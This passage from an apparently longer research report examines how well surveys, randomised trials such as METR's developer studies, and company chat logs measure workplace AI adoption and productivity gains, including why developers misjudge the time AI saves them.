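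The figure also depends on which scores count as frequent use. Counting scores of 3 and above raises the standard form's figure to 69.2%, and counting only 5s lowers it to 46.2%. A score of 0 meant "Rarely", so people who never use AI had no separate answer. Among teams that used the standard form, the share of frequent users ranged from one in five to five in seven, but in a team of five, one answer moves the share by 20 percentage points.

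The survey is still useful to the company. Of the 65 people interviewed with the standard form, 59 either knew of no AI policy or were unclear about its details, and managers can act on that whatever the true level of use. Interviewees also mentioned practical obstacles, such as doubts about whether staff may give sensitive information to AI tools. But the people interviewed were those who were available and willing, so the results don't give an adoption rate for the company. They also don't show how many hours people use AI, whether it saves time, or whether use is growing. The company would need logs of the same people's use to find out how accurate the scores are.

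### What the surveys agree on

The surveys all show a large rise in adoption. Gallup's figure for any use rose from 21% in 2023, according to TechSpot's *Use of AI in the workplace triples in two years*, to 50% in early 2026. The Census business series rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, with the same wording throughout.

The surveys agree less about recent months. The Real-Time Population Survey's adoption figure fell from 45.2% in May 2026 to 40.5% in August, and Brown has found no explanation. Business adoption kept rising over the same period, so the fall may be noise. Summer holidays could reduce the hours people spend with AI, but they shouldn't change many answers to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

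A single unusual quarter can change a forecast substantially. The share of work hours that AI assists fell from 6.3% in May to 5.3% in August, the same two waves. Extending the growth since late 2024 at a constant percentage rate gives about 23% by the end of 2030 with the May figure, but only 10% with the August one. The LEAP experts' median forecast of 18% lies between the two.

The ranking of occupations and industries is more stable than the overall figures. The St. Louis Fed finds the highest adoption in business, finance, computing and management jobs and the lowest in personal services, and its ranking of tasks barely changes between waves. In the Northeastern survey, 74% of workers in information and technology save at least an hour a week, compared with 20% in hospitality and service. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts adoption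 at 39.7% of businesses in the information sector and about 14% in retail.

Health care is an exception. Its businesses are slightly more likely than average to use AI, but its workers are less likely than average to say AI saves them an hour a week. A clinic where one doctor uses AI to write up notes counts as an adopter, even if none of the nurses use it.

The surveys also support the St. Louis Fed's description of AI use as "widespread but shallow". Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, executives most often said they themselves used AI for up to an hour a week. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that even frequent users mostly spend less time searching and writing, and collaborate as much as before. The small share of work hours spent using AI is therefore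 a better starting point for forecasting automation than the large share of workers who use it, even though it is harder to measure.

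## How close do developers' estimates of time saved come to measured savings?

Developers' estimates of the time AI saves them can be badly wrong, and two experiments found errors in opposite directions. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers believed that AI had shortened their tasks by a fifth, when it had lengthened them by about as much. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type, participants underestimated the time they saved. Neither trial tested tools like the coding agents of late 2026, so the size of today's error is uncertain.

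### Why a counterfactual question is harder

Developers can report from memory whether they used an AI tool, and although they may forget, their answers could be checked against a log. Estimating time saved also requires them to imagine something that never happened. For a bug fix, a developer has to judge how long the fix took, imagine how long it would have taken without AI, and compare the two. Developers rarely fix the same bug twice, so they seldom find out whether they imagined the unassisted time correctly.

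A small error in estimating how long a task would have taken without AI can cause a large error in the estimated time saved. Suppose a fix took 60 minutes with AI and would have taken 70 without it. A developer who thinks it would have taken 84 minutes overestimates by only 20%, but will report saving 24 minutes instead of 10.

The words "without AI" are also ambiguous. The essay *cyborg evals* argues that engineers working without AI today are much slower than engineers were before language models existed. In its hypothetical example, a task that took an engineer without AI 8 hours in 2024 takes 20 hours now. If an engineer with AI finishes it in 4 hours, the speedup is 2x compared with 2024 but 5x compared with working without AI today. A forecaster estimating how much AI has sped up software development since 2024 needs the first figure, but a respondent thinking about last week may well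 give the second.

*we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests removing this ambiguity with a common unit, hours of work by an unassisted engineer in 2022. To use it, researchers would need old records of how long people took on tasks that AI models haven't seen in training, and few such records exist.

A randomised trial measures how long tasks take without AI, so nobody has to imagine it. Researchers randomly choose which tasks allow AI and which forbid it, then compare the average times. They can then ask the same people how much they think AI helped.

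### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind that METR ran with 16 experienced developers. The developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years.

Each developer listed real bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded how long each task took, including any changes reviewers asked for. After the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their times overall. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

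| Source of the figure | Change in task time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimates after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

Many hours of experience with the tools barely changed the developers' estimates of the time they saved. They estimated that AI cut their time by 20%, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast. Their measured time rose by 19%, so they actually worked at 0.84 times their usual speed. They therefore overstated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

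The measured times also came from the developers, who noted how long they had spent on each task. Becker and colleagues checked some of them against screen recordings. These notes are still much better evidence than the estimates made after the study, because they cover a definite period that had just ended and don't require guessing how long the work would have taken without AI. If a developer always records 10% too little time, the error cancels out when the researchers divide the average time with AI by the average time without it. If AI made time seem to pass faster, the error wouldn't cancel out, but the real slowdown would then be larger than 19%.

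Developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and recorded time was 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which shows that estimates can rank tasks well and still be far too high or too low on average.

The measured effect is uncertain because the study included only 16 developers. The confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 39% increase in completion time. The developers estimated a 20% decrease, so their average error could be anywhere from 22 to 59 percentage points.

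### Why AI slowed them down without their noticing

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complex, which made them harder for AI. Much of what a developer needed to know about them wasn't written down. AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Finally, developers were too optimistic about AI, which presumably led them to use it on tasks they could have done faster alone.

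The experiment's design probably didn't cause the slowdown. Developers who worked in their usual kind of editor were also slower with AI, and very few used AI on tasks where it was forbidden. It is harder to rule out that AI led developers to do more work on each task. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, and if some of that was useful extra work, comparing times understates AI's benefit. But the developers who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others, when extra work should have slowed them down more.

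One plausible reason the developers overestimated the time they saved is that AI made the work easier without making it shorter. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output or doing nothing visible on screen. Some said working with AI took less effort, and a person who judges time by effort would count that as time saved.

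AI can also produce code that seems finished long before it is. METR (2025) had AI agents attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The code often did what the task required, but it needed more tests, tidier formatting or better structure before anyone could use it. The problem persisted with later agents. According to its *Notes*, METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Developers who remember how quickly the working code appeared may overestimate the time they saved because they forget how long it took to make the code acceptable.

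Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that the slowdown would occur in other settings. Their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they expected better AI to speed up even the developers they studied.

### A second trial that missed the keenest users

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that METR began in August 2025. The 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

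| Trial and group | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the data alone don't establish that AI sped developers up. METR (2026) nevertheless thinks AI probably helped these developers more than the results suggest. It also thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of that increase.

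The main problem is a selection effect. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people who expected the most from AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

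A trial can miss a large saving entirely if developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to one hour each, so the ten tasks take 73 hours instead of 100, a saving of 27%. If the developer submits only the seven tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving. An accurate report of 27% would then look exaggerated when compared with the trial result.

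Selection on this scale couldn't justify the largest self-reports. Suppose the withheld tasks would have filled 30% of a developer's working hours without AI, and AI cut the time for the rest by 4%, as it did for the new recruits. Even if AI did the withheld tasks instantly, work that takes 100 hours without AI would still take 67, a speed uplift of about 1.5x. If the withheld tasks would have filled half the hours, the limit would be about 2.1x. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers. But these limits apply only to people who joined the trial, using the tools of the time, and the keenest AI users didn't join.

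Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Counting all the waiting time would make AI look slower than it is. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI, and others were less likely to finish such tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the finished tasks would understate how long work takes without AI, and so understate AI's benefit. But developers who are out of practice at working without AI would take longer on those tasks than they once did, which would exaggerate its benefit.

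METR judges that the errors mostly make the measured gain too small. The result for new recruits is therefore better treated as something like a lower bound, which is how Kokotajlo used it. A 4% cut in time is a speedup of 1.04x. Since self-reports may overstate the gain, the true speedup for these developers probably lies between what the trial found and what they would claim.

### Speed, value and the choice of tasks

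An accurate self-report and a well-run trial can still give different figures, because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks quicker. METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people would have done before AI, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of their work.

METR illustrates this with an engineer who writes documents and pull requests, which are packages of code changes submitted for review. A document takes one hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer needs a balance of both, so METR assumes that

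value = √(number of documents × number of pull requests)

Under this formula, the engineer gets the most value by spending half of the time on each. In a ten-hour day, that means:

| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours needed without AI | Hours needed with AI | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before AI | 5 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 2.24 |
| Day with AI | 5 | 5 | 30 | 10 | 5 |

The old day's work now takes six hours instead of ten, an uplift of 1.67x. The new day's work would have taken 30 hours without AI, an uplift of 3x. The value of a day's work has risen from 2.24 to 5, an uplift of 2.24x. All three figures are correct, and the engineer has made no mistake about time.

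Value uplift lies between the two speed figures for a reason that isn't specific to this example. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix of tasks and done 1.67 times as much of everything. The engineer chose a different mix, so the gain must be at least that large. Without AI, the new day's work would take 30 hours, but the engineer could produce more value in 30 unassisted hours by writing more documents and fewer pull requests. The new day's work is therefore worth no more than three times the old day's. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the same relationship for any number of tasks, in a model where people divide a fixed amount of time between tasks to produce the most value.

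The argument depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task, and the early-2025 trial gives reason to doubt that they do. Someone who overestimates AI's help may spend more time on tasks where it saves little, and METR acknowledges that this could reverse the order of the three measures. The argument also depends on people choosing the most valuable tasks rather than the most enjoyable ones.

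The gap between speed and value can become very large when AI can do a long project almost unaided. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a project that someone takes on only because AI has made it take so little effort, such as the academic's small website in the earlier example.

A survey question about how long last month's work would have taken without AI measures uplift on new tasks, which is the highest of the three figures. METR's trials measure something in between, because developers chose their tasks knowing they might or might not be able to use AI. Some of the difference between surveys and trials therefore doesn't come from faulty memory.

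### What technical workers reported in 2026

METR tried to separate speed from value in its survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answers were a speed uplift of 3x and a value uplift of 1.4x to 2x. To measure value, it asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI could replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. The months and the fraction should roughly agree, since someone who would have needed two months would have produced half the value in one. But the answers differed noticeably, so even careful wording leaves a lot of room for error.

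METR also asked respondents to estimate value uplift at three dates. The median respondent remembered 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The remembered figure is close to the 1.25x that developers in the early-2025 trial believed they had achieved. A year of hindsight and the publication of a trial showing a slowdown don't seem to have changed the typical view of early-2025 tools. However, the two groups did different work, and developers can produce more value without working faster.

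METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group in the survey. METR tentatively thinks the best explanation is that its staff answered more accurately because they knew developers in the earlier trial had overestimated AI's help. They may instead have overcorrected, or had work that AI helps with less. If reading about a study can change people's answers, those answers partly reflect their opinion of AI rather than their memory of their own work.

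Seven respondents gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions, and METR examined each case:

- In two cases, METR could see public work done with AI and was confident that the respondents had overstated its value.
- In two others, it doubted the claims because they didn't match its impression of what AI agents could do.
- One respondent did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this had increased the quantity of output more than its value.
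- The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

METR didn't confirm any of the seven claims, but it could see only part of the evidence, since valuable work inside a company may not be publicly visible. Seven extreme answers are also weak evidence about a median. They matter more for averages, which a few claims of this size can raise considerably.

The sample may also over-represent AI enthusiasts. METR found respondents through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains. METR removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for contradictory or impossible answers, but this check would miss answers that were consistent but wrong.

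The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. This shows that people value the tools, but METR considers it weak evidence about productivity. Employers receive much of the benefit of faster work, and employees may pay for tools that just make their jobs more pleasant.

METR recommends that AI companies survey managers or productivity researchers instead of relying on individual staff. Managers can see whether a team finishes more work, but they may not be less biased. In Asana's research on workplace AI, leaders viewed it much more positively than their staff did.

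### Other evidence on perceived and measured gains

METR said in its survey report that its early-2025 trial was the only study it knew of that measured both perceived and actual gains for the same people, but the older Copilot trial also did so. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), developers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork completed a programming task 56% faster with Copilot but estimated their gain at about 35%. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) also describes an experiment in which developers underestimated their gains from Copilot.

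The underestimate could be due to chance, because the confidence interval for the measured gain runs from 21% to 89% and includes the participants' guess. The task also suited AI unusually well. Participants wrote a very basic web server, a standard exercise that probably appears many times in AI models' training data, and they could see the tests their code had to pass.

Developers in the two trials gave fairly similar estimates of time saved, 20% and 35%, even though the measured effects were a 19% slowdown and a 56% gain. People may tend to report a moderate benefit whatever the real effect. Two trials are too few to establish this pattern, but if it holds, self-reports will be too high where AI saves little time and too low where it saves a lot.

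Studies inside companies have mostly collected either developers' estimates of time saved or measurements of it. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) found that developers surveyed at the bank BNY disagreed about how useful AI tools were. The study's interviews identified six factors that matter for productivity, some short-term and others long-term. A developer who says AI makes work faster may be thinking of only one of these factors.

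Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used work records from about 700 firms and found that coding agents increased the lines of code written by 30%. They found no significant increase in finished work and could rule out an increase larger than 12%. Reviewing took longer, and more of the code needed revision. Developers at these firms could truthfully report that they write code much faster, even though extra work for their colleagues offsets part of the time saved. *Vibe Coding* (2026) similarly contrasts a survey in which most developers felt more productive with telemetry that showed a steep rise in review times.

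*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of AI coding assistants, found that positive effects were most common when studies measured perceptions, and that neutral and negative results were much more common with objective measurements. The studies also differed in people, tools and tasks, so the pattern doesn't show how much any individual exaggerates. The review also found that developers who reported benefits were often critical of the tools, so enthusiasm alone is unlikely to explain all the positive answers.

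Self-reports can also change sharply from one year to the next. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes an annual Atlassian survey in which the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% one year to 26% the next. The share fell even though AI tools improved greatly in that time and METR's respondents thought their gains had grown. The people surveyed may have changed, or developers may have got used to working faster with AI and stopped counting it as time saved.

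### Comparing one model with another

Researchers can compare two AI models instead of asking anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot, published in November, in which participants spent eight hours speeding up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

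This design solves two problems of the late-2025 trial. METR chooses the task, so participants can't withhold tasks where AI helps most. Everyone gets a capable model, so they have less reason to refuse to take part. Task substitution can't inflate the result either.

The 1.8x figure measures Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.6, though, not the speedup from either model compared with working without AI. Fable 5's total uplift on this task would be about 3.6x if Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed, but 1.8x if Opus 4.6 made no difference. Making a script run faster is also an unusually clear goal, and the gain could be much smaller in work where people spend most of their time deciding what to do. The pilot is therefore more useful for estimating how quickly uplift is growing than for checking a claim that AI makes someone three times as fast.

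### How large is the error today?

Developers probably still overestimate the time AI saves them, at least on work they already know well. In the early-2025 trial, they overestimated the savings both before and after using the tools, and outside experts were even further off. METR's check of the tenfold claims also suggests exaggeration, as does the fact that surveys tend to find larger gains than field experiments.

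This evidence can't show how large the error is in late 2026. As METR points out, most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys are from 2025 or later, when AI was much better. Part of the gap could therefore be real progress. The 16 developers in METR's first trial were also working in a setting where AI was unlikely to help, and even a moderate estimate of time saved will be too high when AI actually slows developers down.

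Even if today's developers make the same error as those 16 did, there is more than one way to correct for it. A reported 3x speedup is equivalent to a reported time saving of two-thirds.

| Assumption about the error | True speed uplift when people report 3x |
|---|---|
| Reports are accurate | 3x |
| People overstate their speed by a factor of 1.5 | 2x |
| People overstate the share of time saved by 39 percentage points | 1.4x |

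The trial fits both kinds of correction equally well, because it measured the error at only one level of uplift.

The second trial weakly supports treating developers' overstatement as a constant factor. Measured speed with AI rose from 0.84x in the first trial to 1.22x among developers who returned for the second, an increase of about 45%. In METR's survey, the median value uplift rose from 1.3x, as respondents remembered it, to 2x over a partly overlapping period, an increase of 54%. Reported growth may therefore be more accurate than the reported level. The comparison is rough because it compares speed with value, and the result for returning developers is very uncertain. It also offers little support for forecasts that extrapolate the excess over 1x, as the AI Futures Project's simple model does. In early 2025 people believed this excess was about 0.3, but it was below zero in the first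 trial.

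## What do chat logs record, and where do they mislead?

Chat logs record exactly how many messages people send to a company's chatbot and when they send them. They don't record whether a message was for work or what job the sender does. AI companies use an AI model to guess this from the text, so figures such as the share of work-related messages are estimates, and some are misleading. Logs are useful mainly for their scale. METR's trials measured a few dozen developers, while ChatGPT's logs cover hundreds of millions of people in all kinds of jobs.

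### How a conversation becomes a statistic

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied what people use ChatGPT for without reading anyone's messages. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They counted all the messages that people sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro).
2. They drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. They left out people who were under 18, logged out or banned, people who had opted out of sharing their chats for AI training, and conversations that users had deleted.
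3. Software removed personal details from the messages.
4. An AI model read each message, along with up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation, and labelled it. One label says whether the message was for work, another gives its topic, and a third matches it to one of about 330 work activities in the Occupational Information Network, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation.

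For the first label, the model judges whether a message seems likely to be part of someone's work. Its instructions give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. But an employee could send the first about a private grievance, and a beautician could ask the second for a client.

Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they never observe the correct label for a chat. They compared the model's labels with human judgements of chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share, and found a high correlation. This shows that the model labels chats much as a person would, but a person reading the same text could also be wrong.

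### Exact totals and estimated shares

The message totals in the study are exact, while the split between work and other uses comes from the labelled sample.

| Messages per day on consumer plans | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages (counted) | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |
| Work messages (estimated) | 213 million | 716 million | 3.4 times |
| Other messages (estimated) | 238 million | 1,911 million | 8.0 times |
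| Work share (estimated) | 47% | 27% | |

Work messages to ChatGPT more than tripled even as their share of all messages fell, so a forecaster who saw only the share might think people were giving up ChatGPT for work. The share fell mainly because existing users changed what they used ChatGPT for, rather than because new users differed from old ones.

Some of the fall could also come from work moving to accounts outside the study, which excludes business and education plans. When an employer buys ChatGPT for its staff, their work messages disappear from the consumer data but their private ones stay. Technical help, which includes programming, also fell from 12% of messages to about 5% in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had moved to coding agents and other tools outside ChatGPT. A category's share of one product's log can therefore fall while use of AI rises.

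Labelling errors can distort the trend as well as the level. Suppose the model mislabels one message in ten, in both directions. Then:

labelled work share = 0.9 × true share + 0.1 × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives 46% in June 2024 and 21% in June 2025. Work messages would have grown 2.7-fold instead of 3.4-fold, even though the model was equally accurate in both years.

The sampling method could bias the figure in the other direction. Taking one message from each conversation counts a short chat as much as a long one, and Chatterji and colleagues describe weights that correct for daily volume but not for conversation length. If work chats tend to be longer than private ones, work makes up more than 27% of messages.

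In February 2026, OpenAI turned the study into a regular data series called Signals. OpenAI labels 100,000 messages a month for it and adds random noise to the results to protect privacy. The newer releases suggest that the earlier pattern has continued:

- OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and other uses kept to its past trend in the first quarter.
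- OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task when they are at work as when they aren't.
- OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, still leaves out business accounts and the coding tool Codex, and warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical uses.

The labels can also change between releases. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorts messages into 53 categories, compared with 24 in the original study, so people would appear to use ChatGPT for more kinds of task even if their behaviour hadn't changed.

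### One survey and three sets of logs

The St. Louis Fed compared logs from three companies with workers' accounts of the tasks they use AI for. Deming, one of the researchers, also worked on the ChatGPT study. The workers' accounts come from four waves of the Real-Time Population Survey between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 13,900 employed respondents in all.

Each respondent types in a job title and confirms the closest match. The survey then shows the ten most important tasks for that occupation, according to the government database. Respondents tick the tasks they regularly do, 4.7 on average, and then the ones they regularly use AI for. The researchers used these answers to calculate what share of all AI use goes to each of 332 types of task.

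The ChatGPT figures come from OpenAI's Signals data. The Claude figures come from *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), in which Anthropic matched conversations to tasks in the government database. The Copilot figures come from Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025), which separates the user's goal from what the AI does. The St. Louis Fed used the user goals, because the survey also asks about the worker's task.

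| Sources compared | Correlation across 332 tasks | Correlation of task rankings | Correlation across nine broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

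All the correlations in the first column are below 0.4, so the logs differ from each other as well as from the survey. A forecaster can't treat any one of them as the truth when judging workers' answers.

The rankings are more alike, especially among the three logs. An ordinary correlation depends heavily on the few tasks with very large shares, and these differ between sources. A single task accounts for 50% to 64% of the total squared difference between the survey and each log.

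Grouping similar tasks makes the ChatGPT and Claude data nearly match, which suggests that much of the difference between them comes from fine distinctions between tasks. Grouping doesn't bring the Copilot data closer to the other two. The version of Copilot that Microsoft studied was originally part of its search engine, Bing, so people probably used it more for looking things up.

### Why so many chats count as editing

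The St. Louis Fed traces much of the disagreement to how AI models match chats to tasks. Each task in the government database describes an activity and its purpose in a particular occupation, but the models usually have only the text of the chat.

An economics professor might ask a chatbot to analyse data for a research project. In the database, this request belongs under "Research topics in area of expertise". A model classifying the chat without information about the user's job may instead label it "Analyze data to identify trends, relationships, or patterns", which isn't one of the tasks listed for economics professors.

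Chats from many occupations are therefore grouped under a few generic tasks. The next table shows the largest task in each source, with some names shortened.

| Task | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers whose occupation includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Design computer systems or software | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
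| Gather information from paper or digital sources | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Direct an organisation's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

If the 2.4% of workers whose occupations include editing had sent all the editing chats, each would have sent about six times as many chats about editing as the average worker sends on all topics. More likely, lawyers, managers and scientists also have ChatGPT edit their documents, and the database counts that editing as part of drafting contracts or preparing reports. The ten largest tasks make up 46% to 61% of use in the logs but 22% in the survey.

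This explanation fits the data well, but the St. Louis Fed didn't test it directly by relabelling the same chats with the users' occupations attached. Differences between the companies' users probably matter too, but the researchers couldn't tell how much.

In the survey, only people whose occupation lists editing among its ten main tasks can report using AI for it, so 0.1% is far too low an estimate of editing's share of AI use. Managers who say they use AI to "direct organizational operations" could be drafting emails, analysing sales or asking for advice. Earlier waves of the survey asked about basic activities instead, and writing came first, which agrees with the ChatGPT logs. Surveys and logs may therefore agree better when the categories describe what people do rather than why they do it.

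Giving the model each user's occupation wouldn't remove all the ambiguity. TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT* reports that people also bring ChatGPT work they would otherwise take to a colleague or specialist. For example, a shop owner's chat about a contract may look like a lawyer's.

### Using chat shares to predict which jobs AI will affect

Mislabelled chats can distort forecasts of which jobs AI will change. Researchers often estimate each occupation's exposure (how much of its work AI can do or already does), then compare employment in more and less exposed occupations. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, for example, combines the government database, a measure of what AI could do in theory, and Anthropic's own usage data. The St. Louis Fed cites this and three other studies that use occupation shares from Claude chats, and considers such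 shares likely to be inaccurate.

To see how the error arises, suppose a town has 20 editors and 980 accountants, and only the editors' occupation includes editing. In one week, each editor sends five editing chats, and 400 of the accountants send two each.

| | Editing chats sent | Editing chats assigned from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 editors | 100 | 900 |
| 980 accountants | 800 | 0 |

The method assigns 45 chats to each editor instead of five and counts none of the accountants' editing. A forecaster might therefore blame AI if a local newspaper closed for unrelated reasons and dismissed its editors, but overlook AI's effect if it reduced the demand for accountants.

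Even perfectly labelled chats wouldn't show how many people use AI for a task. The St. Louis Fed breaks the number of chats about a task into three parts:

chats about a task = how common the task is × share of those doing it who use AI × chats needed each time

Suppose half of the people who write reports use AI to do it, and so do half of those who translate letters. If writing reports is four times as common and takes three times as many messages, it will generate twelve times as many messages even though adoption is the same. OpenAI counts messages while Anthropic counts whole conversations, so a task that needs a lot of back-and-forth counts for more in OpenAI's data.

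Chat logs also omit people who don't use AI. In the survey, the task explained only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raised this to 44%, because some people use AI for much of their work while others with similar work hardly use it. No task reached 70% adoption. A forecaster can't tell from how common a task is in the logs whether most people who do it use AI for it.

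Readers can easily mistake a figure about occupations for one about workers, as happened with Google's study of its own AI products. Google matched 15 million interactions to occupations and tasks. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* explains that in the median occupation with recorded use, 21% of tasks crossed Google's usage threshold. But Axios' *Google* (2026) reports that the average worker uses AI for 21% of tasks. A task could cross the threshold when only a few of the people who do it use Gemini, or fall short because they all use ChatGPT. The average worker's share could therefore be higher or lower than 21%.

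Chat shares can still be useful in a forecast if the other inputs come from elsewhere. If every use of AI takes the same number of chats, the St. Louis Fed's model gives:

productivity gain = share of work that AI assists × average gain on assisted tasks

Forecasters can use chat logs to weight tasks when averaging the productivity gain, but they need a survey or another source for the share of work that AI assists. If AI assists 5% of work and raises productivity on that work by 30%, the overall gain is 1.5%. If the true share is 10%, the gain is 3%, so any error in the survey figure changes the estimated gain proportionally.

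### Missing users and missing chats

Each company's logs describe its own customers, who may differ from other companies' customers. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations. Part of this gap exists because the ChatGPT figure includes non-work messages. But technical help of all kinds made up just over 10% of ChatGPT's work messages in July 2025, so most of the gap remains. A forecaster who relied on Claude's logs alone would greatly overestimate programming's share of AI use, while ChatGPT's consumer logs leave out the programmers who use coding agents.

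Filtering can make the figures harder to compare. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Anthropic started with about a million conversations and kept only those about work. The results therefore omit any work chats that the filter wrongly discarded and count any private chats that it kept as work. Anthropic (2026) has since used Claude to classify each chat as work, study or personal use, so readers can see all three.

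People who opt out of sharing their chats, and so are left out of OpenAI's sample, may also differ from other users. Lawyers and doctors who handle confidential information, for example, have more reason than most to opt out. If they use ChatGPT mostly for work, the sample understates both how much ChatGPT use is for work and how much their professions use AI.

Counts of users are less exact than counts of messages. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in July 2025, but someone with two email addresses can be counted twice. ChatGPT identifies logged-out users by a browser cookie, so a person who clears it or switches devices is also counted again. If one person in ten had two accounts, 700 million accounts would belong to about 636 million people, and messages per person would be 10% higher than messages per account. Double counting therefore makes adoption look too high and use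 per person too low, though the error is small compared with those in the task labels.

### Checks from outside the companies

Outside researchers can only partly check company reports because the companies control the data. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel as saying "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel helped lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that combines seven existing collections of chats users agreed to share. It contains 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between about 5,000 users and 52 AI models.

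The collection covers several companies' models, so researchers can compare the models using the same labels. It averages only five conversations per user, and it is too small and too old to check a company's figures for 2026. Like the chat histories that individuals donate to researchers, it is better for testing methods than for estimating national totals.

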